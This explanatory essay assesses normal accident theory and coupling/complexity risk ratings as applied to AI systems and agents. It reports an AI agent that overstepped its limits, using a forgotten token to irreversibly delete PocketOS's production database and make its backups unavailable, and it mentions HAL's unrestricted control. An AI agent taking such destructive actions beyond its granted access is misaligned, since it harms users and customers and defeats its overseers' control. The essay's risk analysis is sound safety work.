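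| Valve position | Seconds | High | Linear | Medium |
| Rate of flow | Seconds | High | Moderate | High |
| Reaction temperature | Minutes | Medium | Complex | High |

Coupling is looser at the end of the chain because a large tank takes time to warm up. Complexity is greater there because other valves affect the flow and some reactions speed up as they get hotter. An analyst who assessed only the chain up to the valve would report a medium risk and miss the possibility of an explosion further along.

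### Where to draw the boundary

The scheme depends on where the analyst draws the lines between the AI component and the rest of the system, and between the system and its surroundings. Williams and Yampolskiy quote Perrow's remark that people "could argue interminably" over such lines, and they suggest repeating parts of the analysis with the lines in different places.

A rater would have judged the link between Waymo's taxis and the remote staff loose if they drew the system boundary around one car, but tight if they drew it around the whole fleet.

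Repeating the analysis with different system boundaries produces several ratings, and the scheme has no rule for choosing between them. Acting on the worst rating is cautious, but almost any system looks dangerous if the boundary is drawn widely enough.

A target gets a rating only if someone lists it. In a footnote, Williams and Yampolskiy mention a robot vacuum that became tangled in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Paramedics had to free her. They admit that this was more harm than they had expected from such a robot. Their analysis covered furniture, stairs, water and very small pets, but not people lying on the floor.

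### Coupling that tightens under stress

Some connections are usually loose but tighten in an emergency. Williams and Yampolskiy note that the pressures in HAL's chambers can suddenly start to affect one another, and that a crew's relationships are usually forgiving but can become tightly coupled under stress. They still rate the coupling of the crew's relationships as medium. Using the rating for a crisis would have raised the accident risk from high to catastrophic.

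Organisations can go through a similar change. Accident researchers use the term practical drift for staff gradually departing from written procedures because their own methods are more efficient. This loosens the coupling between their work and the procedures. When an incident then requires everyone to coordinate closely again, they are out of practice. An analyst who visited before the incident would have seen a loosely coupled organisation.

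An analyst can rate each connection twice, once for an ordinary day and once for the worst day they can reasonably imagine. The second rating is more speculative, but it is the one to use for shared staff, backup power and anything else that many components need at once.

### Features that count twice

Perrow counts feedback loops as complexity, while Williams and Yampolskiy count them as coupling. But their 2021 scheme also defines complexity by sudden changes in behaviour, which feedback can cause, so an analyst can count the same loop as both.

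Whether a feedback loop raises the coupling rating as well as the complexity rating can make a large difference to the accident risk. A system with medium coupling and moderate complexity has a medium accident risk. Adding a feedback loop makes the risk high if it raises only the complexity rating, and catastrophic if it raises both ratings.

Williams and Yampolskiy rate the coupling of a robot vacuum's movement as medium, partly because small changes in a room may drastically change the robot's path. By their own definition, though, such sensitivity is a sign of complexity.

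Later writers disagree about what counts as coupling. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score AI agents on "temporal coupling" and give continuous feedback loops the highest score. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) instead puts feedback loops under non-linearity, which is closer to Perrow's classification. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), "strong coupling" means that agents are too close and too similar, and trust one another even when the others' actions do harm.

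Two analysts can both report tight coupling when one has found a short delay and the other has found five agents that accept whatever they read without checking it. A report can avoid this ambiguity, however it defines coupling, by listing the delay, the number of links, the feedback loops and the available slack separately. It should also state whether each loop amplifies or corrects errors, because a loop that corrects them, such as a thermostat's, should not be counted as a danger.

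### The advice to add central control

Williams and Yampolskiy restate Perrow's dilemma about central and local control as a trade-off in which centralisation reduces complexity but increases coupling, and decentralisation does the opposite. Yet they recommend adding central control around any AI component with a medium or higher accident risk.

Under the paper's own risk table, central control may not lower risk, because it helps only if it reduces complexity more than it increases coupling. Suppose it lowers complexity by one level and raises coupling by one level. A system with medium coupling and moderate complexity would then have high coupling and linear interactions, and its risk would still be medium. A system with medium coupling and complex interactions would stay at high risk.

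The advice is awkward to apply to HAL. The scheme recommends more central control because the risk for life support is high, but Williams and Yampolskiy say a main problem was that one agent on the ship already had "complete unrestricted control". They propose regular monitoring of HAL and an easier way to shut it down.

Central control may mean something milder here. The example for the vacuum is an app that shows the robot's map and lets the owner control the robot, which adds little coupling and makes the robot easier to observe. The advice is sound if it means giving people a good view of the system and a way to stop it, but risky if it means sending more decisions through one component. The other half of the recommendation, reducing complexity, doesn't have this problem.

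High reliability theory offers a partial solution. Williams and Yampolskiy describe organisations that centralise goals and safety culture but let staff make decisions locally. An AI system could similarly have one set of safety limits for all sites and an off switch at each site. Someone would still have to decide who takes charge when a fault at one site affects another.

### Coarse categories and disagreement between raters

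Williams and Yampolskiy defend their three levels of coupling by saying that finer distinctions "are likely to become arbitrary". They also accept that the line between linear and complex is subjective, since a process that confuses a new operator may look simple to an experienced one. They wanted a scheme that was neither too rigid to use nor too subjective to be useful.

This is a reasonable defence, but the text's next paragraph contradicts it by using a score from 1 to 5. The scheme has no rule for converting these scores into the table's three levels. A system that scores 4 for both coupling and complexity has a catastrophic accident risk if 4 counts as high, but a medium risk if only 5 does. Using the three levels from the start would avoid this.

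Fewer categories do not guarantee that people will agree. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, had a language model classify 177,436 tools developers had published for AI agents, and asked experts to check samples. One measure of agreement was Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Question | Categories | Experts | Match with the model | Kappa |
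|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tool read data, analyse it or change something? | 3 | 14 | 81% | 0.7 |
| Does it work in a constrained or an open environment? | 2 | 6 | 72% | 0.3 |

Agreement was lower on the question with two categories than on the one with three. This may be partly because kappa tends to be low when most items belong to one category, and 86 percent of the tools were for constrained environments. It is also easier to see whether a tool changes a file than to decide how open its environment is.

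Two engineers can both measure how many seconds pass before a valve moves, but they may disagree about whether the plant's overall coupling is "medium". Williams and Yampolskiy report no test in which separate analysts rated the same system, and they say their scheme still needs to be applied to real problems.

### Sammarco's experiment with a lighting controller

Raters can also count connections instead of relying on judgement. Sammarco, an engineer who studied the safety of mining machinery for the US government, tried this in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005).

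Sammarco used a simulated office-light controller with five sensors. It kept the room at a chosen brightness as the sunlight changed and switched to another setting when the office had been empty for a while. People could override it with buttons. He represented the controller as a graph in which each point is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable depends on another.

He then calculated 15 measures from the graph. One was cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths, which for a simple graph is

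links − points + 2.

A chain of four points has three links, so the result is 1. One of Sammarco's examples has four points and seven links, so the result is 5. Other measures counted the arrows that enter a point and the arrows that leave it. The number leaving a point indicates how many variables depend on it.

Thirty-two volunteers from Sammarco's institute used a more complex and a simpler version of the controller in three scenarios. Half used the versions in one order and half in another. After each run they rated how predictable, observable and usable the system was, from 1 to 5. Observers who did not know the purpose of the study took notes, which counted for 30 percent of the final scores. Sammarco dropped the data from four volunteers who had given almost nothing but top marks, because the observers' notes contradicted their ratings.

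People gave the simpler version higher scores for predictability. Its median score was between 4.4 and 5.0, depending on the scenario, compared with between 2.4 and 2.6 for the complex version. The simpler version also scored higher for observability and usability, but by smaller margins.

Five of the 15 graph measures passed Sammarco's threshold, a correlation of 0.25 with a statistical combination of the variables. Their correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, and a version of cyclomatic complexity had the strongest. Higher complexity went with lower scores from the volunteers.

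This is modest evidence that a graph can predict how confusing people will find a system. Everyone used the same two versions in the same three scenarios, which left little variety for telling 15 measures apart. Sammarco says nobody knows whether the five measures would work for other systems, and that they cannot predict outcomes by themselves. The study also measured people's impressions, not their mistakes or accidents.

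Sammarco's study provides little information about coupling. He started with 13 features from Perrow's theory and chose three that he associated with linearity: interconnectivity, common-mode connections and interacting controls. Perrow lists all three under complexity rather than coupling. The study did not measure slack or timing, and the arrows in its graph don't show whether a change takes a millisecond or a day to pass along them.

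Counting links also leaves out what they lead to. One extra link raises cyclomatic complexity by 1, whether it goes to a desk lamp or to a mine's ventilation. A dense graph would count as evidence of tight coupling under Williams and Yampolskiy's definitions, although Sammarco used such graphs to measure complexity.

### Rating what an agent can reach

Several methods from 2026 put less weight on overall coupling and more on how much damage an agent could do, which engineers often call its blast radius.

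*Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on security when agents delegate work to one another, gives each resource a score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity.

Scope reflects how many people and systems are affected, and sensitivity reflects how confidential the data are. With the paper's illustrative values, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a customer's personal record 0.72, an email to an outsider 0.78 and a production database 0.88.

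The formula treats irreversibility as a separate factor, but its inputs are not precise enough to justify scores with two decimal places. With equal weights for the three factors, the personal record would score 0.77 and the email 0.73, which would change their order. The paper's security proof requires only consistent scores, not exact ones. The weights would matter much more to a company that used the scores to decide which resource to protect first.

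The ARC framework by Liu and colleagues scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of 12 dimensions, including temporal coupling, system reach, blast radius and reversibility. A single 3 puts the agent in the top risk tier, so low scores elsewhere can't offset one serious danger. The framework also calculates the average score, but under its published rules this never changes the tier. The middle tier's threshold is an average of 1.5, which requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and any such score already puts the agent in the middle or top tier.

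The rule probably puts many agents in the top tier. If each of the 12 scores had an independent one-in-ten chance of being a 3, 72 percent of agents would have at least one. A company could then use the framework to identify agents that need care, but not to decide which of them to examine first.

Other methods follow the links between agents. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose that banks keep their inventory of agents as a graph. If one agent fails a safety check, the software blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In a simulation with 17 agents, one agent's failure blocked six other agents and left ten running.

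Their risk score also caps the contribution from an agent's tools, so that a long list of tools cannot by itself move the agent into a higher tier. The cap prevents harmless tools from adding up to a false alarm. But a short list can also be dangerous, because an agent that can only read files and send requests may be able to find a password and use it.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes reach from coupling. Reach is the harm that one agent can do if it uses all of its access. Coupling is a network of dependencies between agents, where each link has a probability of passing a problem from one agent to another.

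The distinction is useful because two agents with the same expected harm can need different remedies. Suppose one agent works alone and can do 100 units of harm. Another can do only 10 units itself, but has a 50 percent chance of passing its error to each of 18 other agents that can also do 10 units each. Its expected harm is 10 + 18 × 0.5 × 10 = 100, the same as the first agent's. The obvious remedies are to narrow the first agent's permissions and to check the second agent's messages.

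A system's reach is hard to establish. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), a study of security investigations in cloud systems, points out that a program can get permissions indirectly, through roles it is allowed to take on or through rules that cover many resources at once. An analyst has to follow these paths from one resource to the next, and if she misses one, she may give low priority to the resource that most needs protection.

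### The PocketOS deletion, rated twice

The deletion of PocketOS's database shows how much overlooking one link can change a rating. The table rates three targets under the 2021 scheme, first as PocketOS could reasonably have seen them before the accident and then with the misplaced token included. The ratings are judgements.

| Target | Before: coupling and complexity | Risk | After: coupling and complexity | Risk |
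|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test volume | High, linear | Medium | High, linear | Medium |
| Live data | Low, linear | Low | High, complex | Catastrophic |
| Car-rental customers | Low, moderate | Low | Medium, moderate | Medium |

The agent always had immediate access to the test volume, so that rating stays the same. The live data seemed separate, but the token connected the agent to it within seconds, and the deletion also made the backups unavailable.

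The rental companies felt the effects the next morning and could rebuild some bookings from other records, so medium coupling seems fair. But Crane writes that some of his customers cannot operate without his software, and an analyst who gave that more weight would rate both coupling and risk as high. He also describes a target that few people would have listed. After he restored the old backup, newer customers were missing from his database, but the payment system continued to bill them.

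Every method here starts from the links the analyst knows about, so more categories would not have helped PocketOS. If the analyst included the token, the ARC framework would give the agent a 3 for blast radius, and *Bounded Agents* would give the database a score near 0.88. Otherwise, neither method would have a basis for connecting the agent to the database. Narayanan and Nagaraj's graph relies on dependencies that developers declare, and nobody would have declared a forgotten token.

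Williams and Yampolskiy's estimate of maximum damage was probably the best chance of finding the link. A human adversary with the agent's access would search the files for passwords and tokens and try them, so an analyst who made the estimate carefully would have searched for them too.

She would then have needed to know what the token allowed, and Railway could find this out more easily than its customer could. The forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how another customer deleted the wrong production volume with the same command on 13 April 2026, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the command had no grace period and quoted documentation that warned of permanent deletion. A Railway engineer could therefore have rated this link as tight, while a customer who had used only the website would have expected to have two days to undo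 a mistake.

PocketOS could have tested its token's permissions without risk by creating another token the same way in a spare account and using it to try to delete an empty volume.

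## Does coupling predict accidents?

Rating a system's coupling is worth the effort only if tightly coupled systems have more accidents than loosely coupled ones. Perrow thought they did, at least when the systems were also complex, but he argued from case histories and placed industries on his chart by judgement. Very few researchers have tested the idea with data.

### The causal claim

The claim is that tighter coupling raises the share of faults that become accidents, whatever happens to the number of faults. If a system has f faults a year and a share c of them become accidents, it has f × c accidents a year. If f stays the same, a higher c therefore means more accidents.

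Accident counts alone cannot show this, as three imaginary plants illustrate.

| Plant | Faults a year | Share that become accidents | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled, well maintained | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Loosely coupled, well maintained | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Loosely coupled, badly maintained | 400 | 0.5% | 2 |

Someone who compared only the first and last plants would conclude that coupling made no difference. To measure c, she would also have to count the faults that did not lead to accidents. She would also need to measure complexity, because Perrow expected tight coupling to be most dangerous where faults interact in unexpected ways.

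### Wolf's refineries

Frederick Wolf, of Pacific Lutheran University, tested normal accident theory on oil refineries. His paper, *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), reported that the theory had been tested very few times in the 17 years since *Normal Accidents* was published.

In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied a sample of 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. He tested whether an index of interactive complexity and the availability of resources, his proxy for coupling, predicted the number of accidental releases of hazardous substances large enough for US law to require a report. Resource availability was related to the number of releases (p = 0.01), meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong in about one sample in 100.

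Wolf took this as support for Perrow, so presumably refineries with fewer resources had more releases. The p-value does not measure how strong the relationship was. In a sample of 70, a simple correlation of about 0.31 would give that p-value, and resources would then account for roughly a tenth of the variation in releases.

Resources are a reasonable stand-in for slack, since a refinery with money can afford to keep spare staff and equipment and to take the time to stop a process. But money also pays for maintenance and training, which reduce faults. Wolf's outcome depends on f × c, so we cannot tell from the result whether resources changed f or c.

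*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a paper with the same sample size and period, gives a reason to suspect that f changed. It found that resource availability was also related to the refineries' injury rates. Many workplace injuries are falls, cuts and strains, which have little to do with how fast a fault spreads between processes. If better-funded refineries had fewer of these injuries too, they were probably better run in general. The paper also controlled for complexity and coupling, so it treated resources as separate from coupling, whereas Wolf treated them as a factor associated with coupling.

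Capital spending on health, safety and the environment was unrelated to either releases or injuries. One possible reason is that refineries spend more after a bad year, which would hide any benefit. The injury figures may also be incomplete. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* that petrochemical plants gave their riskiest maintenance work to outside contractors, whose deaths did not count in the industry's statistics.

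Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. Two refineries with identical equipment can differ in slack because one has fewer people on shift. Uber similarly reduced slack when it cut its test crews from two people to one without changing how the car's parts were connected. A stronger test of the theory would compare the share of process upsets that led to a release at each refinery.

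### How many accidents the theory covers

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that Perrow's theory applies to very few accidents and that its main terms are poorly defined. In a later article, he argued that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident, because management failures explain it. Perrow's own account gives this some support, since three of the four failures had happened before and managers had a chance to learn from them.

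Perrow agreed that system accidents are rare, and he himself excluded Bhopal and Chernobyl from the category. But the claim about coupling does not depend on how many accidents are system accidents. Knight Capital's accident was a component failure by his standard, yet a fast connection with no cut-off made an ordinary mistake ruinous. Hopkins's objection therefore weakens Perrow's claim that some accidents are inevitable more than it weakens the claim about coupling.

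The complaint about definitions is harder to answer. Sammarco mentions this criticism too, and he tried to supply the missing measurements for complexity with his lighting experiment. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out that Perrow has only one kind of coupling, while engineers distinguish several, including coupling through time, control, data and structure.

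They also quote a footnote in which Perrow admitted that he might have judged coupling partly from a rough idea of how often each kind of system had accidents. For example, an analyst who knows that air traffic control has few accidents may assume that it is loosely coupled and then look for evidence. Perrow wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity" in a scheme built from the systems it describes, and that somebody would have to use more rigorous concepts to test the scheme on other systems. Until then, the positions on his chart cannot count as evidence that coupling predicts accidents.

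### Whether any record could refute it

In *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, Silvast and Kelman (2013) give two reasons why normal accident theory appears impossible to disprove. A normal accident could still happen tomorrow, however long a system has run without one. An analyst can also redraw the system's boundary so that an event does or does not count as a normal accident.

A period without accidents can be evidence against a claim about accident rates. Suppose someone predicts one accident per 1,000 plant-years, and 5,000 plant-years pass without any. If the prediction were right, the chance of this would be e^(−5), or 0.7 percent, so the prediction was probably wrong. Perrow's theory does not predict a rate, but the weaker claim that tightly coupled systems have more accidents can be tested in the same way.

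Serious accidents are so rare that it is hard to collect enough data. Suppose that tightly coupled plants have one serious accident per 1,000 plant-years and loosely coupled plants have half as many. With equal numbers of each, researchers would need about 70 accidents for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, which would take about 90 years with a thousand plants. Wolf could work with five years of data because chemical releases are much more common than serious accidents.

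Researchers can deal with the boundary problem by deciding what counts as the system, such as one taxi or the company's whole fleet, before they look at the accident record.

The turn of the year 2000 came close to a real test of how tightly the world's computer systems were coupled. Many computers stored years as two digits, and people feared that these computers would fail and set off other failures around the world. According to *Accidents, Normal*, many systems did fail, including cash machines, credit card systems and traffic lights, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow changed his view as a result, concluding that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". He suggested that his theory suits single hard-wired systems, such as one nuclear plant, which may be only loosely coupled to others. The test was imperfect because engineers had spent years repairing software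 and people were watching for trouble.

Silvast and Kelman would teach the theory even if it were a truism, because societies build technology as though it were false.

### Organisations with good safety records

High reliability researchers, including Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow, such as US air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. These appeared to operate tightly coupled systems for long periods with very few accidents. The researchers credited training, learning from mistakes, backup staff and equipment, and a shared priority on safety. They also found that decisions moved to the people closest to the work; on a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

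Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it had avoided catastrophic failure on the order of tens of thousands of times when it could have failed. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that almost any organisation passes this test. An imaginary navy with 100,000 landings and 50 crashes a year would pass easily, because it would have avoided a crash 99,950 times. They note that carrier landings have a high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities, and they recommend comparing accident rates over a common period.

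Defenders of Perrow's theory mainly reply that the systems in these studies were not tightly coupled, so their good safety records support the theory. Air traffic control divides the sky into separate sectors, limits the handovers between them and keeps enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. The researchers visited aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a carrier can delay or divert its aircraft.

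That reply could also become circular if critics call a system loosely coupled whenever it proves safe. It is not circular here because anyone can check the distance between aircraft or the number of places they can divert to without knowing how many have crashed.

The sailor's power to abort a landing also depends on loose coupling. She can only order a change to a safer state, and a carrier usually operates where there is little other traffic. Leveson and colleagues contrast this with a busy airport, where pilots who aborted a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Stopping was similarly risky for the driverless taxis because of the traffic around them.

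These organisations had other advantages. According to La Porte and Consolini, the staff knew almost everything technical about their work, and the technology changed slowly. Safety was also close to being the organisations' whole purpose, so it seldom competed with production. Companies that sell products in competitive markets cannot simply copy the arrangement.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is the strongest case for the high reliability school. It covers the soundness of submarine hulls and the systems needed to recover from flooding. According to Leveson and colleagues, no submarine was lost in 45 years because its hull failed. But the programme has a narrow aim that almost never conflicts with the Navy's other goals, so its success with one hazard doesn't show that sustained attention can control every hazard of a complex system.

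Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared normal accident theory and high reliability theory using near misses in the handling of US nuclear weapons. Perrow reports that Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate. Leveson and colleagues reply that the same record could show either that the United States was lucky or that its defences worked well. Each near miss includes both a fault and a successful recovery, so near misses can't show which explanation is right unless someone also works out how likely each recovery was.

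### Drift between accidents

Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009) tried to reconcile the two schools. They argued that the theories seem to conflict because they describe different stages of the same process. High reliability researchers study the long period in which an organisation prevents accidents, and Perrow's followers study the system at the point where prevention has failed. Practical drift away from written procedures occurs between these stages.

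The term comes from Scott Snook's study of a 1994 incident over northern Iraq, in which two US fighters shot down two friendly helicopters in clear weather. *Accidents, Normal* gives the wrong country and year for the incident. The helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighters had flown past once to inspect them. Snook traced the shooting to many small mistakes and to units whose working methods no longer matched. More than 1,000 earlier sorties had gone well, so whether a researcher found a reliable organisation or a system accident would have depended on when they visited.

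The reconciliation explains how both schools could have described their cases correctly, but it makes prediction harder, because coupling measured on an ordinary day may differ from coupling on the day of the accident. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledged that adding time did not by itself make either theory falsifiable.

### Accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues reject an assumption they find in both schools, that accidents start with something failing. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although every component worked as specified. Its legs produced a brief signal when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers expected. The software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early.

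An accident still happened even though f, as defined above, was zero. Leveson and colleagues therefore treat safety as a control problem. Engineers state the conditions that the system must maintain, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident happens when one of these conditions is not adequately enforced. Each controller, human or automatic, works from a model of the system's current state, and accidents often follow when that model is wrong. For example, the lander's software wrongly registered that the spacecraft was on the ground, and Uber's software represented a woman crossing the road as a stationary object.

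Their second disagreement with Perrow is about remedies. He argued that safety measures add complexity and so create new ways to fail, and his examples mostly involve redundant parts. In the space shuttle Challenger, cold weather affected both the main seal and its backup, and having a backup had made managers more willing to launch. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal fitted as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

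Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, fit an interlock that blocks an unsafe action, or remove a connection. These changes often make a system simpler. Perrow himself suggested some, such as moving stores of spent nuclear fuel away from the reactors. He and Leveson and colleagues therefore agree that design can loosen coupling, but they differ over whether companies will bear the cost, since tighter designs are often more efficient. Perrow thought society should abandon some technologies, while Leveson and colleagues think engineers can usually find an acceptable compromise.

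They also argue that Perrow's chart fails to predict accidents. It places nuclear weapons and commercial aircraft in the dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and flying is very safe. It places mining among the looser systems, yet mining has a long record of deaths. They also cite the high accident rates of chemical plants, which they count as manufacturing, a category Perrow rated as low-risk. But his chart lists chemical plants separately, in the same corner as nuclear plants, so this example supports his chart.

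The example of mining is a fair objection to using the chart to predict deaths, but not to Perrow's theory, because he expected mines to have component failures. Comparing mines with aircraft also mixes different hazards. Leveson and colleagues observe that a refinery is more dangerous than a teddy bear factory, regardless of how tightly each is coupled, because it contains more energy and poison. They recommend comparing designs with similar hazards, which Wolf partly did by studying a single industry.

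One of their points affects how to read his result. Perrow treated coupling and complexity as independent, but Leveson and colleagues argue that coupling causes complexity, because parts that depend on one another can interact in more ways. If so, a study that adjusts for complexity underestimates coupling's total effect, because it removes the part that acts through complexity.

The control-based account is also hard to refute, because after any accident an investigator can name a condition that nobody enforced. Its value is practical. Before switching a system on, engineers can list the conditions and check what enforces each one.

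### The systems that nobody investigates

Both schools choose their cases by outcome. High reliability researchers looked for organisations with good records, and accident investigators look at systems that failed. Perrow describes the resulting error in *Accidents, Normal*. Investigators find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them, but nobody visits the plants that had A and B without an accident. A third condition may explain why only some of these plants had accidents.

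Suppose that nine out of ten accidents happen in tightly coupled systems. What this implies depends on how common such systems are.

| Share of all systems that are tightly coupled | Accident rate compared with loosely coupled systems |
|---|---|
| 90% | The same |
| 75% | 3 times as high |
| 50% | 9 times as high |
| 30% | 21 times as high |

Accident reports show how coupling can spread damage but not how often it does, because they leave out the coupled systems that ran without an accident. The Tempe crash, the flash crash and the PocketOS deletion are all known in detail because something went wrong.

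Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a system. Perrow describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that federal safety inspectors declared very safe. Shortly afterwards it released toxic gas, and the inspectors returned and called it an accident waiting to happen. An analyst who rates a system's coupling after an accident may have the same bias.

Medical researchers study rare diseases by comparing patients with similar people who stayed healthy. Accident researchers could likewise match each failed system with several of the same kind and age that did not fail, remove every clue to which ones failed, and ask raters to judge how tightly coupled each system was. If the failed systems were rated as more tightly coupled, hindsight and the choice of dramatic cases could not easily explain the difference.

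### The theory applied to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argues that AI systems have the properties Perrow described. Many are opaque, so operators can't trace what went wrong. Many also act quickly in networks or markets, which makes an error hard to stop. Developers have goals besides safety, and competition encourages them to deploy systems before testing them well. Maas concludes that many AI applications may be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. He proposes looser coupling, more varied systems and shared incident reports, but calls these proposals largely speculative.

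His argument is an analogy. It shows that AI systems can have the features on Perrow's list but gives no accident rates, so it is only as strong as the evidence for Perrow's theory. Speed also depends on what people connect a system to, as the trials of cooling software in buildings showed.

Maas makes an exception for systems whose outputs people act on slowly, such as algorithms that advise on prison sentences, where officials may have time to spot errors. Predictive policing weakens that exception, because extra time does not help officials spot errors when their own records are distorted.

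Other writers have taken up different parts of the debate. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) draws seven lessons for AI from system safety, the engineering field in which Leveson works. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) warn that machine learning can fail unpredictably and seriously impair the system around it, and that these failures will do more harm as it spreads to power plants, hospitals and weapons.

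Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation could speed up a conflict until leaders lose control of it, but could also process warnings faster and give leaders more time to decide. In the second case, automation adds slack, so a count of AI systems in nuclear operations would not show whether coupling had become tighter.

### What AI incident records lack

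Lupo (2023) assessed the quality of AI incident databases and called for a strategy for gathering and analysing such data, so that regulation can adapt to it. The basic obstacle to using these databases to test whether coupling predicts accidents is that they leave out systems that had no accident and most faults that somebody caught in time. Those cases would still be missing even if the databases had a perfect entry for every AI accident of 2025 and 2026.

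Records of the best-documented accidents of those years have the same gap. Crane and Railway described the PocketOS deletion in enough detail for an outsider to rate the delay, the permissions and the backups, but neither published how many other customers' agents could access a token with the same permissions. Waymo's figures for the San Francisco power cut are more useful because they include successful crossings as well as stoppages, but they do not give a failure rate. None of these records is enough to estimate c.

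In experiments with groups of AI agents, Xie and colleagues planted faults and found that far fewer reached the final product when a program checked the agents' messages. The check loosened the coupling by letting the group stop a fault before it spread. This is direct evidence that coupling affects accident risk, though the tasks were simulated and the researchers designed the errors to spread.

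Companies could collect similar evidence from live systems. Some near misses are easy to record, although Maas worries that nobody may recognise one in an opaque AI system. For example, when a server refuses an agent's request to delete a database, its log can record a fault that did not become an accident. Researchers with enough of these logs could compare the share of destructive requests that got through at companies with different delays and permissions.
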